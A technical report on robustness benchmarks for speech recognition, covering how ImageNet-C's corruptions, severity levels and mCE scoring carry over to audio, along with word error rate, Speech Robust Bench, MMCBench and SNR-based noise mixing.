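# Common-corruption benchmarks for speech recognition: which corruptions carry over from ImageNet-C and how severity is set

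## What ImageNet-C measures and how speech recognition is scored

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. A recognizer that transcribes an audiobook with few mistakes may do much worse on the same sentences when a dishwasher runs in the background, when the speaker stands across a tiled room, or when a phone network has compressed the audio. A common-corruption benchmark measures that loss of accuracy. Its designers take clean test recordings, digitally damage them in ways that occur in ordinary use, and count how many more mistakes recognizers make. They choose the types of damage without looking at any particular recognizer. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the image-recognition test set that speech researchers later adapted to sound.

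### The design of ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labeled with the object it shows. An image classifier learns from one part of the collection and then names the object in photographs it has not seen. Its error rate is the share it gets wrong. To build ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich ran ImageNet's validation images, which are used for testing, through 15 programs that each imitate one kind of damage, or corruption. The corruptions fall into four groups.

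| Group | Corruption types | Where the damage comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Dim light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a textured pane, a camera in fast motion |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, haze, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, local distortion, enlargement of small images, lossy file formats |

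ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five severity levels each, from barely visible to extreme, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. Where possible, corruptions also vary within a level, so that no two images get the same fog, for example. All the files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage.

What the 75 copies estimate is *corruption robustness*. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $c$ for a corruption drawn from a set $C$. Corruption robustness is then

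$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

the classifier's average accuracy over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness is a worst case instead: the accuracy that remains when someone picks, from all sufficiently small changes to the image, the one that does this particular classifier the most harm.

ImageNet-C's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. The benchmark's summary score instead gives all 15 types equal weight, so frost on a lens counts as much as JPEG compression, which most people encounter every day. Two researchers chose the 15 types, and the score approximates everyday performance only as well as their selection matches the corruptions people encounter.

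*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), the first version of the work, said that a classifier should not train on any of the benchmark's 75 corruptions. The 2019 version discourages the practice and tells researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Researchers may still train on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and use the usual cropping and mirroring. For tuning a model before the test, the benchmark provides four separate corruptions, one for each group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and color saturation).

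The rule exists because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on. People can easily recognize a dog through a new Instagram filter, but networks often fail on unfamiliar changes to an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an experiment by Vasiljevic and colleagues in which fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it handle other types. A good score from a model trained on the test corruptions would therefore overstate how well it handles new ones.

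### Corruption Error, mCE and Relative mCE

Corruptions differ a good deal in difficulty, which a plain average of error rates over the 75 sets would ignore. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by using AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, as a baseline. Averaged over the five levels, AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of the images under changes of brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise. An error rate of 55% would therefore be unremarkable for brightness but a large advance for impulse noise.

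So they divide. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity level $s$, the Corruption Error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c.$$

AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate gives more weight to errors on easy corruptions. A percentage point of error under brightness moves the mCE about 1.6 times as far as a point under impulse noise, because AlexNet's error rate is 56.5% under brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise.

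Any baseline gives the mCE a usable scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even an imaginary one that gets every image wrong, which would make the mCE a plain average. But the baseline also determines how much each corruption counts, so changing it can reverse the ranking of two classifiers with similar scores if one is better in fog and the other is better with noise. The choice also matters for speech, where researchers later had to find a substitute for AlexNet's errors.

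A second score deals with a different problem. A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few mistakes on anything, damaged or not. To isolate the loss that the damage causes, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the error rate on clean images at each level, for the classifier and for AlexNet alike:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

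The average over the 15 types is the Relative mCE.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. Take a toy benchmark with only two corruptions and these invented error rates, already averaged over the five levels:

| | Clean | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| New classifier | 20% | 64% | 45% |

The new classifier's Corruption Errors are 64/80 = 80% for fog and 45/60 = 75% for brightness, so its mCE is 77.5%, clearly better than the baseline's 100%. Relative mCE subtracts each classifier's clean error before taking the ratios. Fog raises the new classifier's error by 44 points and the baseline's by 40, which gives 110%. Brightness raises them by 25 and 20 points, which gives 125%. The new classifier's Relative mCE is therefore 117.5%, worse than the baseline's, although it makes fewer mistakes on clean images and under both corruptions.

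ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet, cut the clean error from 43.5% to 23.9% and reached an mCE of 76.7%, but its Relative mCE was 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that the better mCE mostly reflected better overall accuracy. Other designs improved on both measures. DenseNet-121 makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%), but its mCE is 73.4% and its Relative mCE is 92.8%.

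I would not put too much weight on the relative score alone, though.

Suppose the new classifier in the example cut its error on clean images from 20% to 10% but performed the same on corrupted ones. Its mCE would not change, but its Relative mCE would rise from 117.5% to 155%, even though it classified no image worse than before. Because Relative mCE divides by AlexNet's loss, it is also more sensitive to corruptions where that loss is small. AlexNet loses only 13.0 points to brightness, against 48.8 to impulse noise, so a point lost to brightness moves the Relative mCE nearly four times as far. Later work on *effective robustness* instead accounts for clean accuracy by comparing a model's performance on shifted data with what its performance on standard data would predict.

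### Transcripts and word error rate

A recognizer receives sound as a waveform, a list of numbers that track the air pressure at the microphone from instant to instant. The sampling rate is the number of these values per second, commonly 16,000 for speech recognition and 8,000 for telephone-quality sound. A recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so one made at 8,000 samples per second loses everything above 4,000 hertz, including much of the hiss that separates an *s* from an *f*.

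The recognizer's output is a transcript, and here speech departs from image classification. A classifier gives one answer per image, right or wrong. A transcript has no fixed length, and it can contain wrong words, lack words that the speaker said, and include words that nobody said. The standard score, word error rate (WER), counts all of these against a reference transcript that gives the correct words:

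$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}\times 100\%,$$

where $S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number of deleted words, $I$ the number of inserted words and $N$ the number of words in the reference. The counts come from the smallest set of edits that turns one transcript into the other.

If the reference is "please open the kitchen window" and the recognizer produces "please open a kitchen", the output has one substitution (*a* for *the*) and one deletion (*window*), so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. If the reference is "turn left" and the output is "turn the left on now", the recognizer got both reference words right but inserted three extra words, so the WER is 3/2, or 150%.

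Unlike an image classifier's error rate, WER can exceed 100%. A recognizer that returns an empty transcript scores 100%, because every reference word counts as a deletion. It therefore scores better than a recognizer that fills a noisy stretch with enough invented sentences to push its WER above 100%. Whether that ranking is right depends on the use, since someone reading captions may well be better off with a blank than with invented text.

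Small conventions also affect the error rate. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that applies the ImageNet-C approach to speech, removes punctuation and capitalization from both transcripts before counting errors. For a whole test set, it follows the common practice of dividing total errors by total reference words. The two sentences above then give five errors over seven words, or 71%. Averaging the two sentences' rates would give 95%, because the two-word command would count as much as the longer request.

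The same researchers measure robustness with WER degradation (WERD), which is simply

$$\mathrm{WERD}=\mathrm{WER}_{\text{corrupted}}-\mathrm{WER}_{\text{clean}}.$$

WERD uses the same subtraction as the numerator of the Relative Corruption Error, and it can likewise favor the worse recognizer. If traffic noise raises one recognizer's WER from 5% to 20% and another's from 15% to 28%, the second has the lower WERD (13 points against 15) even though its WER is higher in both conditions. Reports of WERD should therefore include the clean WER.

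The clean baseline also depends on whether the corruption is simulated or real. When researchers corrupt a recording by computer, the clean and corrupted versions contain the same speaker and the same words, so the difference in WER is due to the corruption. Real recordings of accented speech or dinner parties have no clean version. For these, Shah and colleagues subtract the WER on audiobook recordings, using LibriSpeech for English and Multilingual LibriSpeech for Spanish. The result therefore also includes the effect of every other difference between a dinner party and an audiobook, such as vocabulary, half-finished sentences and people talking over each other.

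WER can exceed 100% in practice. Nvidia's Canary model has a WER of 3.2% on clean Spanish, but Shah and colleagues report a WERD of 205% for it on accented Spanish, which means more than two errors for every word spoken. They found the model quite robust to the other non-adversarial corruptions of Spanish speech. A single result that large can dominate an average over many conditions in a way that no image corruption could.

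### Noisy-speech tests before 2019

Speech researchers were testing on damaged input long before ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech research has paid more attention to common corruptions than to adversarial ones, because street noise, chatter and wind are always around and recognizers still struggle with them. They also borrowed histogram equalization, which standardizes the statistics of the input and had already helped speech recognizers in noise. When they fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images processed with a variant of it, the mCE fell from 76.7% to 74.5%.

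The datasets they cite include the Aurora framework, which Hans-Günter Hirsch and David Pearce presented in 2000. According to ISLRN's registry entry *AURORA Project Database 2.0* (2014), the project began as an effort to standardize the software that extracts features from sound in distributed speech recognition, where a phone extracts the features and a server does the rest. Its best-known product, Aurora-2, consists of spoken strings of English digits, sampled 8,000 times per second, with recorded noise mixed in. The noise level is expressed as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to that of the noise, in decibels. A lower SNR means more noise relative to the speech.

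*rVAD* (2019) describes three test sets. Set A has noise from a subway, a babble of voices, a car and an exhibition hall. Set B has noise from a restaurant, a street, an airport and a train station. Set C repeats the subway and street noise but passes the speech through a different channel filter. Each of these ten combinations is tested clean and at six SNRs from 20 down to −5 decibels, which makes 70 test conditions, five fewer than ImageNet-C. To summarise the results, *Feature Normalisation for Robust Speech Recognition* (2015) averages accuracy over the levels from 20 to 0 decibels. Droppo and Acero's *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions* describes a weighted mean over the three sets as standard.

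Aurora-2 had a version of the rule about unseen corruptions. One of its two training sets includes the noises of test set A but not those of test set B, so comparing results on the two test sets shows how much a method depends on having seen the noises in training. Droppo and Acero found this dependence in 2005 with a transform that learns to adjust the features of noisy speech. On set A it cut the WER from 7.16% to 6.37%. On set B its best result was a cut from 7.38% to 7.21%, and after four rounds of training that gain had disappeared and most versions of the transform did worse than no transform. The experiment is small and uses an easy vocabulary, but it is better evidence for keeping test corruptions out of the training data than an argument from Instagram filters.

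Aurora-2's weak point was its vocabulary of eleven words, most of which a recognizer can tell apart by their vowels. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Transfer Learning-Based Deep Residual Learning for Speech Recognition* (2025), but success on digits is weak evidence of how well a recognizer handles conversation. The CHiME series, which has run since 2011 (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, *The CHiME challenges*), aimed at recognition in everyday environments. The 2014 REVERB challenge concentrated on echoing rooms and used both simulated and real recordings.

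Shah and colleagues object that most of these tests were narrow. One dataset covered reverberation, another environmental noise, and another several people talking at once, so developers who picked different datasets got results that nobody could compare. ImageNet-C offered a format for combining such tests, with many corruptions, numbered levels for each, and one summary score that accounts for difficulty. Speech tests already had graded levels and averages, but Aurora-2 sets every noise level in decibels, so car noise and babble at 10 decibels at least have the same power relative to the speech. Fog and JPEG compression have no such common unit, and neither do background noise, echo and playback speed, so "level 3" for each is only a position on its own severity scale.

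## Which image corruptions have a counterpart in speech

Some of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions apply to a waveform almost unchanged. Others, such as frost on a lens, have no acoustic equivalent, and microphones run into problems that cameras never face. Four conditions help to decide what belongs in a speech benchmark:

1. The damage occurs in ordinary use. Kitchen noise qualifies, and a recording played backwards does not.
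2. It comes in degrees, so a benchmark can make it milder or more severe.
3. It does not depend on the recognizer under test, so every recognizer receives the same files.
4. It leaves the correct transcript unchanged. A person listening to the damaged recording could still write down the reference text.

The transcript condition is stricter than its equivalent for images. An image classifier has to name only one object, and a dog half hidden by snow is still recognizable. A speech recognizer has to get every word right, and damage that covers half a second may remove a word completely. Shah and colleagues argue that recognizers should cope with special effects and computer-generated speech because people usually do. That argument applies only when people can still make out the words, because missing words that nobody could recover doesn't show that a recognizer is fragile.

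### The 15 image corruptions in sound

The mapping below is original to this report. "Direct" means the same numerical operation corrupts both images and audio, and "analogy" means only the cause or the effect is similar.

| Image corruption | Nearest counterpart in speech | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | White noise, a steady hiss | Direct |
| Shot noise | None in common use | None |
| Impulse noise | Clicks and crackle from faulty samples | Direct |
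| Defocus blur | Low-pass filtering, which removes high frequencies | Analogy |
| Frosted-glass blur | Low-pass filtering, like a voice behind a door | Analogy |
| Motion blur | Reverberation | Analogy |
| Zoom blur | None | None |
| Snow | None (rain and wind are simply added noise) | None |
| Frost | None | None |
| Fog | Loss of high frequencies as sound travels through air | Loose analogy |
| Brightness | Gain, the volume setting | Analogy |
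| Contrast | Gain, or a smaller gap between loud and quiet | Analogy |
| Elastic stretching | Changes of speed, tempo and pitch | Analogy |
| Pixelation | Resampling at a lower rate | Close analogy |
| JPEG compression | MP3 and telephone codecs | Close analogy |

Gaussian noise is the simplest corruption to carry over, because a program can add a random number from a normal distribution to each sample of a waveform just as it does to each pixel of an image. Shot noise carries over less well, because it grows with the brightness of the image, while a microphone's hiss stays the same when someone speaks louder.

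Blur has two counterparts. A blurred pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the same operation, called convolution, exists for sound:

$$y[n]=\sum_{k}h[k]\,x[n-k].$$

Here $x$ is the original waveform, $y$ the damaged one and $h$ a list of weights. If $h$ is a short, smooth bump, it averages out rapid fluctuations and the voice sounds muffled, which is low-pass filtering. A room impulse response (RIR) is the recording a microphone would make of a single click in a room. If $h$ is an RIR, every sound trails off in a series of echoes. This only partly resembles motion blur, because echoes spread forward in time but never backward, and in a large hall they last long enough for one word to run into the next.

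Pixelation and JPEG compression have close counterparts in speech. Pixelation is like resampling audio at a lower rate, because both keep fewer measurements of the original. JPEG compression is like MP3 compression, which also saves space by dropping detail that people barely notice.

Changes in brightness and volume are similar in how people perceive them, but the arithmetic differs. Adding a constant to every pixel brightens a picture, but adding a constant to every sample of a waveform produces no audible change unless it pushes the signal past its limits. Turning up the volume multiplies the samples, which is closer to what a change of contrast does to pixels. Elastic stretching also has only a loose counterpart in speech. In an image, it warps neighboring regions by different amounts, whereas speech benchmarks usually speed up or slow down a whole recording by one factor. Varying the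 speed within a recording, as a worn cassette does, would be a closer match.

A benchmark can also pair image and sound corruptions by scene. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) tests models that recognize what is happening from video and sound together, and its "Concert" corruption combines ImageNet-C's brightness effect with loud music. Other sounds in the benchmark include sirens, smoke alarms and crowds. This approach adds little variety to a speech benchmark, which has no images, because music, sirens and crowds are all background noise at various volumes.

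### What speech adds

ImageNet-C has no corruption like a competing talker. The snow it adds to images doesn't resemble the objects being classified, but the interference in a café is other people's speech, the same kind of sound the recognizer is meant to transcribe. A fair visual equivalent would be a second dog pasted over the first, with a label for only one of them.

Room echo should be a separate category, although the table lists it as similar to blur, because it depends on the room and the distance to the microphone. Nearly every indoor recording contains some echo.

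An internet call sends speech over the network in short packets. A packet that arrives too late leaves a gap, which the software fills with silence or a guess at the missing sound. This packet loss is common and easy to grade by the share of packets lost, but Speech Robust Bench does not include it.

### How Speech Robust Bench combines simulated and real speech

Besides damaging clean recordings, as ImageNet-C does with photographs, Speech Robust Bench includes recordings that are difficult already. The material falls into six groups.

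| Group | Contents | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | English and Spanish audiobooks, English TED talks | Real |
| Social gatherings | Dinner parties and meetings, with near and distant microphones | Real |
| Speech variations | Accented speech, computer-generated speech | Real and synthetic |
| Environmental effects | Background noise, music, other talkers, echo, room acoustics | Simulated on clean speech |
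| Digital augmentations | White noise, filters, resampling, gain, and effects such as chorus and pitch shift | Simulated on clean speech |
| Adversarial attacks | Added sound computed to mislead a particular recognizer | Simulated on clean speech |

The simulated corruptions use background noises from four collections of recordings (ESC-50, MS-SNSD, MUSAN and WHAM!), and some of the room responses were measured in real rooms.

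The benchmark counts each severity level as a separate scenario, so its 114 scenarios are not directly comparable to ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types. Counted the same way, ImageNet-C has 75. Shah and colleagues do not break down the 114, but the total is consistent with 27 simulated corruptions at four levels each (108), plus accented speech, synthetic speech and four sets of party and meeting recordings. The 27 include the two types of attack and count each noise collection separately. The first version, from 2024, had 69 scenarios, which fits 17 corruptions at four levels plus one voice conversion.

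The clean English speech comes from LibriSpeech (5.4 hours of audiobooks, 40 speakers) and TEDLIUM (3.8 hours of talks, 16 speakers), and the clean Spanish speech comes from Multilingual LibriSpeech (10 hours, 20 speakers). The first version used only LibriSpeech for English. TED talks add a wider vocabulary and less uniform delivery. The dinner party recordings come from CHiME-6 and the meeting recordings from AMI. The CHiME-6 test portion has 13,000 utterances but only eight speakers, so a recognizer that does badly on one or two voices will have a noticeably worse score.

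Simulation gives much more control over test conditions, but dinner-party conversation and accents are hard to simulate, which is a reason to include real recordings as well. With real recordings alone, it is hard to tell what causes the errors. Common Voice, a collection that volunteers record on their own equipment, contains cheap microphones, background noise and non-native pronunciation, often together, so a high WER on it could come from any of them. To isolate accent, Shah and colleagues kept only Common Voice recordings whose speakers had reported a non-American accent and whose sound quality scored well on DNSMOS, a program that predicts listeners' ratings. Of the 640 recordings left, about a quarter had South Asian accents and another quarter had British ones.

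Such a separation is not possible for the parties and meetings, although each was recorded with both a lapel microphone and a room microphone, which helps to show the effect of distance. The real recordings also have no severity levels, and an accent is not damage. These parts of the benchmark are useful, but they do not test common corruptions as ImageNet-C defines them.

The adversarial attacks fit that definition even less, because they depend on the model. For each recording, a program searches for a faint added sound that makes one recognizer's output as wrong as possible. A variant searches for a single sound that causes errors across many recordings for the same recognizer. Each recognizer therefore needs its own attacked files, which is why Shah and colleagues do not distribute any. They also report the attacks separately from the other scenarios. This is sensible because the recognizers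 that performed best under ordinary damage were mediocre against attacks, so an average over both would not represent performance on either.

Most of the simulated and natural recordings are public, except for the corrupted TED talks, whose license forbids distributing altered copies. Anyone who wants to use those has to regenerate them with newly randomized noise, so two laboratories will test on slightly different files.

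### MMCBench and agreement between transcripts

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, chose a different set of corruptions and a different way to score them. Their benchmark, MMCBench, also covers images and written text. For speech it has 16 corruptions, all from audiomentations, a software library of audio effects:

| Group | Corruptions |
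|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, Gaussian noise set by signal-to-noise ratio, short noises |
| Filtering | Band-pass filter, low-pass filter |
| Distortion | Clipping, MP3 compression, tanh distortion (a smoother form of clipping) |
| Time and speed | Fast and slow resampling, fast and slow time stretching |
| Pitch and loudness | Pitch shift, gradual change of gain |
| Repetition and gaps | Repeated part, time mask |

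MMCBench includes MP3 compression and clipping, the distortion that occurs when a signal exceeds the range a device can record. Speech Robust Bench has neither as a separate corruption. MMCBench has no room acoustics or competing talkers, so it is a poor guide to how well a smart speaker will work in a busy kitchen. Its list is also less varied than its length suggests, because Gaussian noise appears twice, once with its loudness set directly and once with it set relative to the speech.

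The score does not use reference transcripts. A recognizer transcribes each recording before and after the damage, and a language model converts both transcripts into lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. If $e(t)$ is the vector for transcript $t$, the score is

$$\sum_{c=1}^{16}100\,\cos\big(e(t_{\text{clean}}),e(t_c)\big),$$

averaged over the recordings. The maximum is 1,600. The best recognizer reached about 1,442, or 90 per corruption, and the weakest one listed about 1,200, or 75.

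This method works on recordings nobody has transcribed. However, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for their benchmark in general, a model with consistently poor output can still get a high score. A recognizer that returned "thank you" for every recording would score a perfect 1,600 despite a very high WER. The researchers also suspect that their similarity measure responds more to changes of meaning than to a few altered characters or words, which is reasonable for a summary but not for a transcript that someone may need to quote.

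Besides a random sample, MMCBench uses 1,000 "hard" recordings from Common Voice. Zhang and colleagues chose the ones for which corruption most changed the transcripts from three existing recognizers: a SpeechT5 model, a small wav2vec 2.0 model and a small Whisper model. Because this selection, unlike the corruptions themselves, depends on particular models, it may put recognizers that resemble those three at a disadvantage. The random sample is therefore the fairer test.

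### Could a listener still write down the words?

Several settings in these benchmarks strain the transcript condition, and a few break it.

At the hardest level of crosstalk in Speech Robust Bench, the second talker is as loud as the first. Someone with good hearing may be able to follow either voice, but nothing in the recording indicates which one to transcribe. If each talker says ten words and a recognizer gets all 20 right, the WER is 100%, the same as for an empty transcript, because the reference contains only the first talker's words and the other ten count as insertions. "Transcribe the main speaker" is a fair instruction when the second voice is clearly quieter, but at equal loudness the task needs another cue, such as a sample of the voice to follow.

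A time mask silences part of the recording, and its effect depends on where the gap falls. Listeners can easily understand a word despite a short gap inside a long vowel, but if the gap covers *not* in "do not open the window", they hear the opposite of the reference transcript. *AVROBUSTBENCH* silences between a tenth and a half of the audio. That may be acceptable for recognizing a continuous sound such as an engine, but no one could transcribe a sentence with half of it missing.

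A milder mask can be harmless on average. In *DEBUG-HD*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) applied such a mask to one-second recordings of single words and measured each result's similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. The average similarity was between 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 0.31 to 0.45 for Gaussian noise. But an average over 50 samples can hide a few in which the mask covered the word.

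Repetition is worse because it can change the correct transcript. If the word "kitchen" is repeated in a recording of "please open the kitchen window", the correct transcript becomes "please open the kitchen kitchen window". A recognizer that outputs this has a WER of 20% against the original text, while one that drops repeated words has a WER of zero. MMCBench would not avoid the problem, since it compares the new transcript with the one from the undamaged recording. Repeating a fragment shorter than a syllable, like the stutter of a bad connection, leaves the words intact and would be a valid corruption.

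Speech at double speed probably passes, since podcast apps offer it and many people follow it without trouble, especially when they can replay a sentence. Speech Robust Bench includes two forms. One shortens the recording but keeps the pitch, as those apps do, and the other also raises the voice by an octave, like a record played too fast. The octave shift doubles every frequency, so whatever was above 4,000 hertz goes past the limit of a file with 16,000 samples per second. What remains has about as much detail as a telephone call, which people can still transcribe.

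The most severe low-pass filter in Speech Robust Bench, at 500 hertz, fails the test because a listener might guess some words from context but could not reliably write the reference text. (The published table says 500 kilohertz, which must be a misprint, since that filter would leave speech untouched.) The filter preserves a voice's melody and rhythm but removes most of what distinguishes one word from another. The hiss of *s* and *f* is gone, and *see* and *sue* sound much alike because the frequencies that separate their vowels are above 500 hertz.

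The obvious way to settle doubtful cases is to ask people to transcribe the damaged recordings. Shah and colleagues instead use software that predicts quality ratings, but speech can sound poor and still be easy to understand, as on a telephone call. Recognizers will still get different scores on speech that nobody can understand, but the differences may mostly reflect whether they output nothing or invent text.

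### Names ending in "-C"

Unlike CIFAR-10-C in image research, the name of a corrupted audio dataset often doesn't refer to one particular set of files. Ghanathe and Wilton, for example, used Hendrycks and Dietterich's ready-made CIFAR-10-C and TinyImageNet-C, two smaller relatives of ImageNet-C. For speech, they had to create their own dataset, SpeechCmd-C, by corrupting Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings of 35 words.

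Ghanathe and Wilton report 11 corruptions but list 12, as they did in their earlier *QUTE* (2024): Gaussian noise, air absorption, seven filters, tanh distortion, a time mask and time stretching. Air absorption mostly removes high frequencies, so eight of the 12 are effectively filters. An equal-weight average over the list would mostly measure how well a model handles filtered speech. The corruptions are also hard to tell apart. A conventional neural network correctly identified the corruption 54% of the time, compared with 85% for the 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. They attribute the lower accuracy to the strong similarity between many of the audio effects.

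*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) also uses the name SpeechCmd-C, but for a different set of corruptions: impulse responses, background noise, reverberation, and changes of timing and pitch, at five severity levels. Both papers study how a tiny device can detect that its model has become unreliable, and *SNAP-UQ* compares its method with QUTE. A reader could easily compare results from the two papers directly, although the datasets share little beyond the original words.

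Other papers have corrupted speech without using the "-C" suffix. *Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2021) applied five "common corruptions" to an earlier release of the same word recordings: amplitude changes, pitch changes, background noise, time stretching and time shifts. *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* (2026) applies Gaussian noise, pitch shifts, time shifts and speed changes at six levels each. The four lists have only some form of noise and some change of timing in common.

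Corrupted LibriSpeech (LS-C) is a narrower dataset. Lin, Huang and Lee made it for *Continual Test-time Adaptation for End-to-end Speech Recognition on Noisy Speech* (2024) by adding ten noises to LibriSpeech, including an air conditioner, a vacuum cleaner, talkative neighbors and Gaussian noise. It has no echo, filtering or compression, and only one severity level, an SNR of 5 decibels. However, *SUTA-LM* (Huang, Lin and Lee, 2025), by the same three researchers, describes LS-C as having the same ten noises at an SNR of 10 decibels, which is much milder, and cites the 2024 paper as the source.

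The difference is large enough to affect results. Both papers test SUTA, a method that adjusts a recognizer to each new recording, on the same wav2vec 2.0 model. With the neighbors in the background, SUTA's WER is above 100% in the 2024 paper and 64.6% in the 2025 one. The noise level may not explain the whole gap, because the later experiments also allowed up to 20 rounds of adjustment instead of ten. A stated SNR can also be wrong. Lin and colleagues note in a footnote that an earlier paper whose setup they followed reported noise at 10 decibels, while its code and results show that it was 5.

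## Additive noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

Decibels (dB) are logarithmic, so the two noise levels stated for LS-C, 5 and 10 dB, differ by a factor of about three in noise power. Lowering the SNR by 10 dB means ten times as much noise power. At an SNR of 30 dB, the noise has a thousandth of the speech's power. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

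### How a program mixes noise at a chosen SNR

Additive noise is the easiest corruption to describe, because the damaged waveform is just the clean one plus the noise. *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models* (2025) writes it as $y(n)=x(n)+v(n)$, where $x$ is the speech and $v$ is noise scaled to a target SNR. The scaling takes four steps:

1. Square every sample of the speech and average the squares. The result is the speech power, $P_x$.
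2. Do the same for the noise recording to get its power, $P_v$.
3. Solve for the gain $g$, the factor that brings the noise to the target SNR.
4. Multiply every noise sample by $g$ and add it to the speech sample at the same position.

Multiplying a waveform by $g$ multiplies its power by $g^2$, so

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{g^2P_v},\qquad g=\sqrt{\frac{P_x}{P_v\cdot 10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10}}}.$$

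Suppose the speech has a power of 0.01 and a recording of a dishwasher has a power of 0.0025, on the usual scale where samples run from −1 to 1. Without scaling, the mixture would have an SNR of $10\log_{10}4$, or about 6 dB. For a target of 10 dB, the noise power has to be a tenth of the speech power, or 0.001. The gain applied to the noise is therefore $\sqrt{0.001/0.0025}$, or about 0.63. A target of 0 dB would need a gain of 2, which amplifies the noise.

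For each test recording, Shah and colleagues pick a noise at random, then cut it if it is longer than the speech or repeat it if it is shorter. Clips in ESC-50, one of their noise collections, last five seconds, while the LibriSpeech test recordings average a little over seven, so a sound such as a door slam can occur twice in one recording.

### Hiss, recorded noise, music and other voices

A program can generate white noise, but the other kinds of noise come from collections of recordings, which differ greatly in size. MUSAN holds 108.5 hours, the test portion of WHAM! 9 hours, ESC-50 2.8 hours and the test portion of MS-SNSD 0.7 hours. The MS-SNSD test portion has 51 clips, so each clip must be added to about 50 of the 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings at each severity level. MUSAN also supplies the music and competing talkers in Speech Robust Bench.

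*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) uses slightly different categories. One is background audio, split into music and noise, in which the speaker stays in the foreground. Competing talkers belong to a separate category for conversation. Crowd chatter counts as noise, which makes sense because a listener usually can't follow any single voice in it.

Two types of noise at the same SNR can harm recognition by very different amounts, because SNR compares only the power of the speech and the noise. White noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies. In a file with 16,000 samples per second, half of that power lies above 4,000 hertz, where speech is weak and noise easily masks the hiss of *s* and *f*. Brown noise, a deep rumble, has most of its power at low frequencies and barely masks those consonants.

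*StableToken* (2025), a study of software that converts speech into discrete symbols, set the level of each noise so that it would not obscure what the speaker said. It used signal-to-noise ratios of 25 dB for white noise, 22 dB for pink noise (which lies between white and brown), and 16 dB for both brown noise and real-world recordings. By that judgment, speech tolerates about eight times as much power from brown noise as from white noise.

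The effect of noise also depends on its timing. Fan noise at 10 dB SNR affects every word about equally, while a dog barking at the same average SNR may mask one word and leave the rest clear. Listeners use the speech they hear between barks to infer the masked word, and a recognizer that uses context can do the same.

A competing voice also contains words, which count as insertions if the recognizer transcribes them. Babble, a mixture of many voices, covers the same frequencies as speech but contains few intelligible words.

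Noise is also hard to keep out of the training data. *Environmental Corruption*, a tutorial for the speech software library SpeechBrain, describes adding noise and reverberation to clean recordings as a common strategy in neural speech processing. *HuBERT-VIC* (2025) trains a recognizer on LibriSpeech with babble, music and natural noise from MUSAN at 5 to 10 dB, then tests it with the same three kinds of noise at 0, 5, 10 and 15 dB. Two of these levels fall within the training range. *StableToken* comes closer to ImageNet-C's rule that test corruptions should not be seen in training, since it trains on 40 of the sound categories in ESC-50 and keeps the other ten for testing.

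### When the stated noise level misleads

Some studies set the amplitude of the noise instead of its SNR. Dong, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *E-BATS*, tested a method that adapts a recognizer to each new recording, and they used white noise with standard deviations of up to 0.02. For noise that averages zero, the standard deviation equals the root-mean-square (RMS) level, the square root of the power. Speech with an RMS level of 0.1 then has an SNR of

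$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.1}{0.02}\approx 14\ \text{dB},$$

which is fairly mild. A quiet utterance with an RMS level of 0.02 has an SNR of 0 dB under the same setting. A single severity level therefore covers very different conditions, and the quiet speakers may account for most of the errors.

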